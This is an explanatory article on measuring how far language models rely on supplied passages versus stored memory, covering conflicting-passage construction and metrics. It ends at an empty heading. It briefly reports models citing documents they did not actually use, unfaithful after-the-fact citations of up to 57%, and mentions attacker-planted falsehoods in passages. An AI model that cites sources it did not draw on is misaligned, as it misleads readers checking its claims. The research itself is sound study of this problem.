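# Measuring how much a language model relies on a supplied passage: matched, conflicting and irrelevant passages compared

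## Two sources for one answer, and why accuracy cannot tell them apart

A language model that receives a passage along with a question can take its answer from the passage or from what it learned in training. To measure how much the model relies on the passage, researchers ask it the same question with different passages and compare the answers.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and the network learns facts in the process. A model's *memory* is what it can answer from its weights alone, with no passage supplied. Research papers usually call this parametric knowledge. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) measured it in T5, a family of Google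 models. They trained the models to answer trivia questions without consulting documents, a task they called closed-book question answering. On the test questions of TriviaQA, a collection from quiz websites, a model with 220 million weights scored 29.1% and one with 11 billion scored 50.1%. They also noted that nobody can inspect what such a model drew on, that it produces realistic-looking answers when it is unsure, and that there is no direct way to update or delete a fact.

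Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual remedy. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system held Wikipedia as 21 million chunks of 100 words. One component, the retriever, turned the question into a list of numbers and picked the chunks whose own lists matched it best. A language model, the generator, then received each chunk joined to the question and wrote an answer. With *x* for the question, *z* for a chunk and *y* for an answer, one version of the system scored each possible answer as

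*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

summed over the best-matching chunks. The first factor is the retriever's weight for a chunk, and the second is the probability that the generator gives to the answer once it has that chunk. Memory has no term of its own. It sits inside the second factor, mixed with whatever the generator takes from the text. Many later systems skip the sum and simply paste the best few chunks into the prompt, which mixes the two sources just as thoroughly. A *passage*, or context, is any text supplied with the question in this way, whether a retriever found it or an experimenter wrote it.

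### Why the source matters

Facts change, but a model's weights stay fixed after training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give the example of football's world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. Retraining a model for every such change costs too much. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* that more money would not fully solve the problem, because one fact appears in the training text in many wordings and changing the weights may disturb other knowledge. Supplying the new fact in a passage is far cheaper, but it works only if the model uses that fact.

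Lewis and colleagues tested whether their system's answers depended on the documents it retrieved. They listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with a copy of Wikipedia from each date. When the copy matched the year, the system named the right leader 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the copy from the other year, it was right 12% of the time for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the documents must have caused the difference.

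Many systems attach citations so that people can trace a claim to its source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the document also helped to produce it. A model that knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, and a reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

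Training a model to give more correct answers does not seem to reduce after-the-fact citation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares search agents trained with rewards for correct final answers with the models they started from. For one agent, Search-R1, the rate of after-the-fact citation on questions from Google searches changed by −1.2 percentage points (95% interval −6.9 to 4.2), which is indistinguishable from no change. The reward did not depend on which passage an answer came from, so training did not penalize the agent for citing the wrong one.

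A passage may also contain a mistake or a falsehood planted by an attacker, in which case the model should resist it rather than follow it. Fouilhé and colleagues want models to use new facts and also to withstand false ones slipped into a prompt. Li and colleagues propose an order of priority in which a relevant passage outranks memory and memory outranks an irrelevant passage. That suits a system whose documents people trust. But an update and a forgery can look identical, so we can't judge whether high reliance is good or bad without knowing where the passages come from.

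### The identification problem

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows the difficulty. The question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the passage states that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the model answers "Germany".

The model may have copied the name from the passage without having the fact in its weights. It may have recalled the name from its weights and would have given it whatever the passage said. Or both the passage and the weights may have made the same name more likely. All three cases produce the same output and receive the same score. Asking a thousand questions of this kind gives a more precise accuracy score but does not resolve the ambiguity, because every question has it. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations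 predict the same data and more data of the same kind cannot be used to distinguish them.

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge and Struggles with Hypothetical Statements*, encountered this problem with 50 easy factual questions. Every model they tried scored perfectly or nearly so when given a sentence that stated the true answer. They then altered the sentences to state something false and asked for the answer according to the text. GPT-3.5 fell below 70 on a 100-point scale under both prompts, and GPT-4 did so under one of its two, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did much better. The models date from 2023 and the question set is small, but the scores on the true sentences had not shown this difference between the models.

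This ambiguity affects much of what common benchmarks measure. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three retrieval question sets without supplying any documents. The models got between 31% and 82% right. On QASC, a multiple-choice set, GPT-5 scored 75% without documents and 93% with the correct ones. Anyone who saw only the 93% would credit the documents with many answers that the model could have given from memory. This overlap is hard to avoid because retrieval systems often search the same texts that models trained on. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that search, customer support and medical question answering all rely on the assumption that an answer consistent with the document came from the document.

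To tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passage, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. Changing memory is possible but awkward. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text so that they store almost no facts. One with 3 billion weights answered 3.8% of a set of factual questions correctly without a passage, against 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. When such a model answers correctly with a passage, the passage is almost certainly the reason, but the model may not behave like the one people actually use. Basmov and her co-authors instead invented entities that no model could have met in training ("Zorg is a stew"). This isolates reading, but the model has no stored facts about these entities that could conflict with the passage. The remaining option is to keep the model and the question fixed and vary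 the passage.

### An early warning

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) got an awkward result from a control experiment of this kind in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. Their system, which ranked first on the public leaderboard, retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They ran it again with random Wikipedia paragraphs in place of the retrieved ones.

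Replacing the retrieved paragraphs with random ones hardly changed the results. The automatic score, which measures the overlap of word sequences with human answers, went from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges who compared the answers in pairs preferred the version with real retrieval 40% of the time and the version with random paragraphs 33%, and called the rest ties. With a second setting of the generator, they slightly preferred the random version, 37% to 31%. Answers written from random paragraphs also shared nearly as many words with the retrieved text as answers written from that text did, although the generator had not seen it when given random paragraphs.

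Part of the explanation is that at least 81% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so the generator could have learned much of what it needed beforehand. The automatic score was also crude, since copying out the question five times earned 20.0. An unchanged score would therefore be weak evidence on its own, and the judges, many of them unfamiliar with the topics, found long answers hard to assess. Still, the scores and the judgments agree, and Krishna and his co-authors urged others to run the same control with random documents.

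Current search agents can answer fewer questions correctly with a search tool that has no useful documents than with no search tool at all. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant to require long web searches. Without search tools, one model answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. With a search tool whose collection contained no document supporting the answer, it scored 8.0%, and the average over six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. These agents lost answers they could have given from memory, whereas Krishna's generator wrote much the same answers whatever it received. A single accuracy score from ordinary use would not have revealed either fault.

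### One question, four runs

The design that grew out of such controls uses three kinds of passage and one run without any. A *matched passage* supports the reference answer, which the dataset counts as correct (here "Germany"). Many papers call this passage the gold context. A *conflicting passage* supports a different answer, called the substitute answer. Longpre and colleagues made theirs by replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the original passage. An *irrelevant passage*, such as a paragraph about plant cells, cannot be used to answer the question. In the *no-passage run*, the model gets only the question, which shows what it answers from memory.

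For a model that does remember whom the United States fought, the two sources would lead to these answers:

| Run | What the passage states | Answer taken from the passage | Answer taken from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | nothing | none possible | Germany |
| Matched | the US declared war on Germany | Germany | Germany |
| Conflicting | the US declared war on Taiwan | Taiwan | Germany |
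| Irrelevant | something about plant cells | none possible | Germany |

Only the conflicting passage supports a different name from the one in the model's memory. In the example that Longpre and colleagues print, the model still answered "Germany", so it relied on memory, but it may have processed the passage too. A person who knew some history would also doubt "Taiwan", and might give the same answer after reading every word.

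The irrelevant passage tests whether a model that can answer a question from memory still does so when the supplied text is useless. If the model answers correctly with no passage but answers wrongly or refuses with the irrelevant one, the passage affected the response even though it contained no information about the question.

The last column can be filled in only if the model has also been run without a passage. When Fouilhé and colleagues contradicted the authorship of well-known books, small models almost never gave the true author. Several of those models could not name a single author even without the contradiction, so their results don't show that they chose the passage over memory. Models also differ in what they remember. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly without documents and Llama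 3.1 answered 49 of the same 100, so a conflicting passage contradicts a correct memory more often for GPT-4o.

*Reliance* means how a model's answer changes when the passage changes. Let *a*(*q*, *p*) be the answer the model gives to question *q* with passage *p*. Measuring reliance means comparing *a*(*q*, *p*) across several passages, with *q* and the model fixed, whereas measuring accuracy means checking whether *a*(*q*, *p*) equals the reference answer for one passage. Reliance describes the model's behaviour and implies no particular account of what happens inside the network.

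A small experiment shows how much the comparison can add. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 37 distinct questions. With the passages that the retriever found, the model was right 77.6% of the time, which is respectable for a retrieval system on modest hardware. With no passage, it was right 83.7% of the time. With true but irrelevant passages, it was never right, because it declined to answer in every run. The retriever sometimes missed, so the first figure does not come from purely matched passages. The difference in prompts matters more. In both runs with passages, the prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied text and otherwise to reply "Not enough information", and the no-passage run had to drop that instruction. The zero applies to this model under this instruction, and the model might have answered from memory under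 a different prompt.

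## How matched, conflicting and irrelevant passages are made

Comparing a model's answers across matched, conflicting and irrelevant passages measures reliance only if each passage is labeled correctly. Researchers usually want thousands of each kind, so they build them with software, and some are mislabeled.

### What each passage calls for

Li and colleagues count a passage as relevant only if it entails an answer to the question, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the answer. Sharing the question's topic or mentioning the same people is not enough. Matched and conflicting passages are both relevant because they entail an answer, while an irrelevant passage entails none.

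Together with their order of priority (relevant passage over memory, memory over irrelevant passage), the test of relevance fixes the response that each passage should bring. If *a*(*q*, *p*) is again the model's answer to question *q* with passage *p*, and *a*(*q*) is its answer with no passage, the target is

*a*(*q*, *p*) = the answer that *p* entails, if *p* is relevant;

*a*(*q*, *p*) = *a*(*q*), if *p* is irrelevant.

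The model should give the reference answer when the passage is matched and the substitute answer when the passage is conflicting. It is not told which kind of passage it has, so it has to judge relevance from the text.

When the passage is irrelevant, the target is the answer the model would have given without it, even if that answer is wrong. Li and colleagues chose this target because a model trained to give the correct answer whatever the passage contains becomes more likely to ignore relevant passages too. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the same standard to score answers given with irrelevant passages in *CUB*, a benchmark for methods that change how models use passages.

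Other researchers want different responses to the same text. Basmov and colleagues told models to reply "None" when the text did not answer the question, even if they remembered an answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) counts the true answer as correct even when the passage contradicts it. The definition by entailment works under any of these rules because it describes the passage without specifying which response to reward.

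Matched passages need checking too, because most datasets have no human labels marking whether a passage answers its question. SQuAD 2.0, a widely used reading test, does have them. The passages in TriviaQA come from a retrieval system, and Li and colleagues found that many of those containing the answer's name did not support the answer. They also required each passage to share words with the question and pass a check by a model trained to judge entailment. When trained on passages checked only for the answer's name, Google's PaLM 62B gave the substitute answer for 20% of a set of conflicting passages. With the stricter filter, it did so for 33%. The gain for T5 XXL was much smaller, from 51% to 54%.

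A passage that mentions an answer can have the opposite effect from one that asserts it. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes two templates for a question such as where someone was born. The first mentions that official logs include an entry with the rival place name. The second states that, according to records, the person was born there. Both contain the rival name, so searching for it would not distinguish them. The researchers used the first template to make models recall the answer and the second to make them copy it.

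### Swapping the answer

The most common way to make a conflicting passage is to edit a matched one, according to the literature review in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). Longpre and colleagues set out the standard procedure, which starts with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer.

1. A program that recognizes names checks whether the answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. It also links the answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Questions with any other kind of answer drop out.
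2. The experimenter picks a rule for choosing a replacement, and the software draws one.
3. The software replaces every occurrence of the original answer in the passage. The replacement becomes the substitute answer.

Longpre and colleagues used four rules. They illustrate them with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates:

| Rule | Where the replacement comes from | Replacement for Saint Peter | Fluent | Correct |
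|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus | another answer of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | a Wikidata entry of the same type, within a chosen range of monthly page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Type swap | an answer of a different type in the dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

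Corpus substitution produces the ordinary conflict. Popularity substitution tests whether a model accepts a famous name more readily than an obscure one. Type swaps are deliberately nonsensical, to test whether a model rejects them.

Replacing a name with an alias creates no conflict, so it is a useful way to check whether editing itself affects the answers. Longpre and colleagues tried this on questions that their T5 model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. At least 15% of the new answers matched neither the original name nor the alias. The researchers read a sample of 40 of these and found that 40% gave the original answer in a wording that the strict scoring had missed. The rest suggest that editing a passage can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same.

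The last two columns of the table come from 80 to 100 questions per rule that the researchers checked by hand. For fluency, they judged whether the replacement fitted the passage grammatically. For correctness, a grader read the question and the altered passage, then highlighted the words that answered the question. The highlighted answer counted as correct if it was the substitute.

With corpus substitution, graders picked the substitute answer in only 82% of passages. They also missed the expected answer in 9% of the unedited passages, so the editing accounts for only about half of the failures. Because the sample is small, the 82% could be off by about eight points either way. But a model that gave the substitute answer 82% of the time would match the people who designed the test, so we shouldn't read the other 18% as reliance on memory.

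A random draw from the dataset often produces an odd replacement, such as a fashion designer at the gates of heaven. Li and colleagues instead had a language model, T5 XXL, propose the replacement. Their prompt described a game of writing fake answers and listed questions with real and fake answers, and the model continued the list. When asked where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, the model proposed Russia instead of Hungary. The researchers threw out proposals that were too long or too close to the real answer, then replaced every mention of it as before.

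Automated swapping now runs at a much larger scale. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, applied it to 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA, drawing replacements from a bank of 76,953 names, and kept 99,094 questions. Of the questions they dropped, 64% had answers that did not match any name the software recognized. Results from swapped passages therefore mostly concern questions that ask who, where, when or how many, and show little about questions that need an explanation.

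### Written arguments and natural conflicts

After one name in a passage is swapped, the rest of the text may still point to the original answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which London replaces Washington, D.C.: "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." When asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C., despite instructions to use the passage.

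Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write the conflicting passages. They first asked the model under test a question without a passage and collected its answer and an explanation. They then replaced the answer with another of the same kind, such as Jeff Dean instead of Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for it. An entailment model checked that each text supported its answer. Finally, they gave the model under test its own explanation as the passage and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, because they took this to mean that the model's memory was not firm. Depending on the model, this happened for between 2.3% and 16.6% of the answers on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

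When given passages with swapped names, the models tended to answer from memory, as Longpre and colleagues had found with older models. When given written passages, the same models mostly accepted the false answer. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, and the London example makes that plausible. But the written passages also add evidence for the false answer, which the swapped passages don't. One example in their paper states that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's official website as proof, and adds that the royal palace is there. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of coherence from that of persuasion, and both kinds of passage differ from what a retrieval system would normally return.

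A third option is to look for passages that already disagree with the model. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), researchers ran each model without passages on five question sets and kept the questions where its answer disagreed with the document in the dataset. The passages are unedited, so they read naturally. The share of questions kept depends on the model. On TriviaQA, 33% were conflicts for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights but only 15% for the stronger Mixtral 8x7B. On NewsQA, a set built from news articles, the figures were 82% and 78% respectively.

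In natural conflicts, the documents support the reference answers, so a model disagrees with the documents mainly where it is wrong. These conflicts therefore test whether a model accepts a correction, while a swapped name in a well-known fact tests whether it gives up a correct answer. Xie and colleagues' method produces both kinds, because they kept questions that the model had answered wrongly. When one model named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, the "conflicting" passage named the right one, Otto Preminger. An experimenter who combines such cases with false passages can't tell whether a high rate of following the passage is a strength or a weakness.

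### Passages that leave the question open

The easiest irrelevant passage to make is one about a different topic, and Li and colleagues took theirs from other questions. They call these passages "easy" and use "hard" for passages that are on topic but do not entail an answer. Other researchers use passages that describe the event in the question but omit the answer. A passage can therefore be useless in at least three ways, which make different errors likely.

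Take the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War, for a model that knows the answer:

- *Random text.* A paragraph about plant cells offers no country to copy, so a wrong answer or a refusal suggests that the mere presence of extra text has disturbed recall.
- *Text on the same topic.* A paragraph about the war of 1898 names an enemy, Spain. A model that answers "Spain" has taken a name of the right type from a passage about the wrong war.
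- *Insufficient text.* A paragraph reports that Congress voted for war in April 1917 and how the vote went, but never names the enemy. The model has to notice that the fact is missing. It may then supply "Germany" from memory, which is right under Li and colleagues' order of priority and wrong under an instruction to use only the text.

A passage that is on topic but doesn't answer the question can mislead a model. Li and colleagues asked models how British art survived in Normandy, but supplied a passage about how *Norman* art survived in *Britain*, mainly as stonework and metalwork. Several models answered with stonework and metalwork. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) report a similar error in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. Without a passage, Llama 2 correctly named the actor who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. It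 answered incorrectly when given a passage about an actor named Jason who was known for playing someone else.

Random passages sharply lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on all five of Yoran and colleagues' question sets. The passages were the top search results for other questions in the same set, so they still contained many names, and some of the errors came from copying those names. Passages chosen this way are closer to the question than a paragraph about plant cells would be, so papers that report results for irrelevant passages should say where the passages came from.

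Researchers get the harder kinds of passage in several ways. Hagström and colleagues used a ranking model to pick the most relevant of the other paragraphs on the matched passage's Wikipedia page. People can also label real evidence. DRUID, a fact-checking dataset that Hagström and colleagues include, pairs claims with text from the internet, and annotators marked each text as supporting the claim, refuting it, insufficient or irrelevant. Only about 17 of the 4,302 test samples (0.4%) were marked irrelevant, which is too few to measure much. *NeoQA* (2025) changes the question instead of the text. Its unanswerable questions contain a premise that the text contradicts or a detail that it doesn't confirm.

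A model's response to an insufficient passage depends heavily on what it learned in training. When Lai and Huang allowed GPT-5.1 to use both the passage and its training knowledge, it declined to answer 5.3% of the time for events before its training ended and 59.7% of the time for later ones. Both rates could be appropriate, since the model had relevant knowledge only of the earlier events.

### Invented facts

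In all of these designs, the model can still draw on its memory. An experimenter can prevent this by asking about things that do not exist, as Basmov and colleagues did with their 50 simple questions. One of the questions is what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and its passage contains the true answer, women's rights. The contradicting version changes this to immigrants' rights. The imaginary version keeps women's rights but replaces Wollstonecraft with "the Zogloxians" in both the passage and the question.

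All the models scored nearly perfectly on the imaginary set, a little below their scores on the true set. This helps explain why some of them did so badly on the contradicting set. They could read sentences of this form, so the trouble must have come from the conflict with memory, and neither of the other sets alone could have shown this.

Longer texts need more than new names. *NeoQA* used a language model to write timelines of fictional news events and checked every name against Wikipedia to make sure it did not belong to a well-known person or place. But the model might still retell real events under new names, and a reader who recognized the plot could then guess the answers. *NeoQA* therefore required each new event to come from a set of mutually exclusive options, which pushed the story away from real history. *FictionalQA* (2025) similarly instructs the model that writes its questions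 to make sure the answers cannot be deduced from knowledge of the real world.

Changing the numbers in a passage can also make it inconsistent or implausible. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, turned 100 Wikipedia introductions into templates and made ten fictional versions of each by replacing the names, dates and quantities. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers must still add up. Events must stay in order, and people's ages must be plausible. Each text has its own set of such rules, and a solver finds numbers that satisfy them.

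Their results suggest that fictional passages don't measure reading alone. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names, all nine models scored between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points lower when the text became fictional. When they failed, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so they were not simply reciting facts about the originals. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to work with, so a fictional passage removes both the stored answer and this help. A lower score on fiction than on fact may partly reflect how unfamiliar the material is.

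The replacement also has to cover every name and number. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of them, accuracy fell until about half were fictional and partly recovered as the share approached 100%. They attribute this to the fact that a half-fictional text contains false claims about things the model still recognizes, so the test measures how the model handles conflict with its memory instead of how it reads without relying on memory.

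Researchers can avoid inventing facts by asking about events after a model's training, but this is a less reliable way to stop the model from answering from memory. The six models that Lai and Huang tested still answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of such questions correctly with no passage. One question based on a news event from April 2026, for instance, asked which office a Virginia politician had held from 2018 to 2022, which a model could have learned in training.

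### Where the constructions fail

A passage can count as conflicting even when the answer it supports is also correct. Suppose the software replaces "Germany" with "Austria-Hungary" in the passage about the First World War. The passage now supports an answer other than the reference answer, which meets the definition of conflicting. But the United States also declared war on Austria-Hungary, in December 1917, so a well-informed model could accept both answers. None of the six checks in Ju and colleagues' pipeline would catch this, because none of them tests whether the replacement also answers the question correctly.

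*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* points out that when a model has not learned a fact, the substitute answer may already be the one the model would give. The passage then contradicts the dataset but agrees with the model. Only a run without a passage can reveal this, and even that run shows only the model's most likely answer.

Replacing the original answer in a passage can leave some mentions of it behind. Ju and colleagues replace exact strings and do not update pronouns or shortened names, so a passage may introduce a man under his new name and later call him by his old surname. One of the three altered passages they print as examples still reads "the Maldives" where it should read "Sri Lanka". If the data contain the same error, a model that answers "Maldives" is following the passage, but the scoring would count it as relying on memory.

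It is just as easy for the software to replace too much. Longpre and colleagues list an item that asks what lies east of the Jordan River, to which the answer is the country of Jordan. The software replaced "Jordan" with "His Airness", a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan, so the passage described "the His Airness River" and no longer named the river in the question. In another item, the software treated an area as an ordinary number, so the passage gave the number of farmers in the United States as "1000 sq metres". The model answered with a different figure from the passage, which was reasonable.

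Some swaps leave a second defensible answer. One item asked where a woman named Abby went to college. In the passage, she graduated from "Canberra" and then earned a master's degree from Georgia State. The model answered Georgia State, which the passage supports but which counts as neither the original answer nor the substitute.

Implausible passages are harder to classify. Ju and colleagues' software changed the actor David Soul's birthplace from Chicago to Amritsar, producing "Amritsar, Illinois" and a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. Taken literally, the text entails that Soul comes from Amritsar, so it meets the definition of a conflicting passage. A careful reader would still suspect an error and might answer "Chicago". If a model gives that answer, we cannot tell from the answer alone whether it reasoned the same way or never used the passage. Short passages, such as Basmov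 and colleagues' single sentences, avoid this problem because they have no surrounding details to contradict the change, but they look little like the documents that a retriever finds.

An irrelevant passage can also hint at the answer without naming it. If the paragraph about the vote in Congress mentioned attacks by U-boats, most people would think of Germany. The passage would not strictly entail the answer, and a search for "Germany" would find nothing. But it would make the right answer more likely, so a model's correct answer might come partly from the hint. One warning sign would be higher accuracy with irrelevant passages than with no passage.

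### Controls

Passages should differ as little as possible except in what they support. If the matched passages came from Wikipedia and a chatbot wrote the conflicting ones, a model might treat them differently because of their length or style. Lai and Huang had one model, Gemini 3 Flash, write all three passages for each question at similar length and in the same news style. When they compared instructions, they kept the passages fixed so that they tested every instruction against the same false claim.

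They also checked each passage for the answer strings. The matched passage had to contain the reference answer, the conflicting passage had to contain the substitute but not the reference answer, and the insufficient passage could contain neither. The software regenerated any passage that failed. This check takes little computation and catches leftover mentions of the full name, but as Lai and Huang acknowledge, a passage can contain an answer without supporting it or imply one without naming it. Ju and colleagues report that all 200 passages they sampled passed a similar audit, but the sample came only from the SQuAD half of their data, and the audit did not test whether the text made sense.

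Entailment models come closer to the definition, but their reliability seems to depend on the text. Xie and colleagues checked 200 of their model's judgments by hand and found 99% correct. When Yoran and colleagues used an entailment model to filter passages from a search engine, it discarded many useful ones. The likely reason is that Xie and colleagues' passages were meant to support one answer and did so explicitly, whereas a web page may support an answer only when combined with what the reader already knows.

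People have to read the passages to find the remaining faults. The most informative procedure is the one Longpre and colleagues used for correctness, in which a reader finds the answer in the altered passage without relying on the label. Lai and Huang released 100 sets of passages for others to review, but no human settled doubtful cases, and the model that wrote the passages also judged the answers. Basmov and colleagues could edit every item by hand because they had only 50 questions. For *MemoReason*, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, rules and questions, and 15 people checked them. The work took about 200 hours for 100 texts, and people had to change almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

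## Turning answers into a measure of reliance

The model answers the questions, and the experimenter sorts its answers. In the First World War example, the reference answer is "Germany" and the substitute is "Taiwan". A reply of "Japan" matches neither, so it goes into a category that papers call "other". The model may also abstain, for example by saying that the passage must be mistaken.

Longpre and colleagues sorted answers into "reference", "substitute" and "other", and did not count abstentions separately. Current models sometimes decline to answer, as GPT-5.1 did in Lai and Huang's tests. A study that counts abstentions as "other" therefore treats a refusal the same as an invented name.

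### What the memorization ratio leaves out

Let *R* be the number of reference answers, *S* the number of substitute answers and *N* the number of all answers, including abstentions. Researchers usually report one of two figures:

follow rate = *S* / *N*

memorization ratio = *R* / (*R* + *S*)

The memorization ratio comes from Longpre and colleagues, who computed it only on questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. It covers only the answers that match one of the two expected names. To see what this can hide, take two models that each answer 1,000 questions with conflicting passages:

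| | Reference | Substitute | Other | Memorization ratio | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Model B | 200 | 800 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

Both models give the passage's answer four times as often as the memorized one. But Model A gives some third answer half the time, so anyone using it to read updated documents would get the new fact in only 40% of cases. The follow rate equals (1 − memorization ratio) multiplied by the share of answers that match either the passage or the memorized answer. That share is 0.5 for Model A and 1 for Model B, a difference that the memorization ratio doesn't measure.

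The ratio does have the advantage of staying the same when the scoring program misses equal shares of the reference and substitute answers. If the program misses a tenth of each because of their wording, the follow rate falls by a tenth. But the ratio becomes unreliable when few answers match either name, since a ratio of 0.2 may then come from one answer out of five. Publishing all four counts avoids the problem, because readers can calculate either figure from them.

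### Published values

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models of several sizes on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, then tested them on passages with swapped names. On questions that appeared in the training set, or whose answers did, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. They saw no sign that the rise was slowing.

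This result comes from an older kind of system. The researchers trained each model on the dataset they then tested it with, so its memory included answers from that training. The ratio also depended heavily on the questions. One model had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions and 1.5% on questions whose answers were new to it, so a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the question set.

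"Other" answers were common throughout. The models trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer much more than half the time. Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that can only copy words from the passage. Its memorization ratio was close to zero because the original answer was no longer in the passage. At least 15% of its answers were "other", and 27% on news articles, although it had answered all these questions correctly before the swap.

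The researchers read 40 "other" answers from the T5 model. The model had invented 19 of them, such as "the oiled bird" as the meaning of *El Pollo Loco* (the crazy chicken). Seven were unrelated words from the passage, and five were different answers that the passage supported. Eight were the reference or substitute answer in a form the scoring had missed, and one fitted none of these groups.

A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, reported much lower ratios. Their model read up to 100 retrieved passages at once, and they replaced the answer in every passage that contained it. With 100 passages, the ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. They compared this with 27% in the earlier work, where the model had read a single passage. Some of their results on Natural Questions were:

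| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Reference | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% | 82.0% | 17.7% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 1.1% | 50.4% | 48.5% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 27.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |

The number of passages in training seems to matter more than the number in the test. A model trained with 100 passages and tested with one still had a ratio of only 1.5%. Chen and colleagues explain this by how often the retrieved text contained the answer during training, 48.5% of the time with one passage and 88.7% with 100. A model trained on text that nearly always contains the answer learns to take its answer from the text. Longpre and colleagues had already found the same pattern, with worse retrieval in training leading to higher ratios.

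The comparison with 27% is imperfect. The two groups used different versions of the dataset, and Chen and colleagues got 14.1% from their own model with a single passage. Each row of the table also covers a different subset of questions, because they kept only the questions that the row's model had already answered correctly. Even so, the two rows for 50 training passages look much like Models A and B, in that both ratios are very small but the follow rates are 82.0% and 50.4%.

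Published rates for newer models vary too much to support a single figure. In CUB, the benchmark by Hagström and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave the substitute answer for 54.2% of swapped passages from Natural Questions and the reference answer for 25.3%, a memorization ratio of about 0.32. For Command A, which Cohere built for retrieval, the rates were 62.7% and 12.3%, a ratio of about 0.16. These rates cover all the questions, including those the models could not answer from memory, so the ratios aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

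On CounterFact, a set of one-sentence facts in which the false version changes a single name, GPT-4.1 mini followed the passage 2.6% of the time with the default prompt and 100% of the time with another prompt. The form of the passage also matters. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that elaborated the same claim. The probability of the passage's answer rose in all 31 models they tested, by a median of 0.19 (range 0.01 to 0.57). Tighidet and colleagues found that half-fictional texts reduced reasoning accuracy in recent models too, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

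### A score for all three passages

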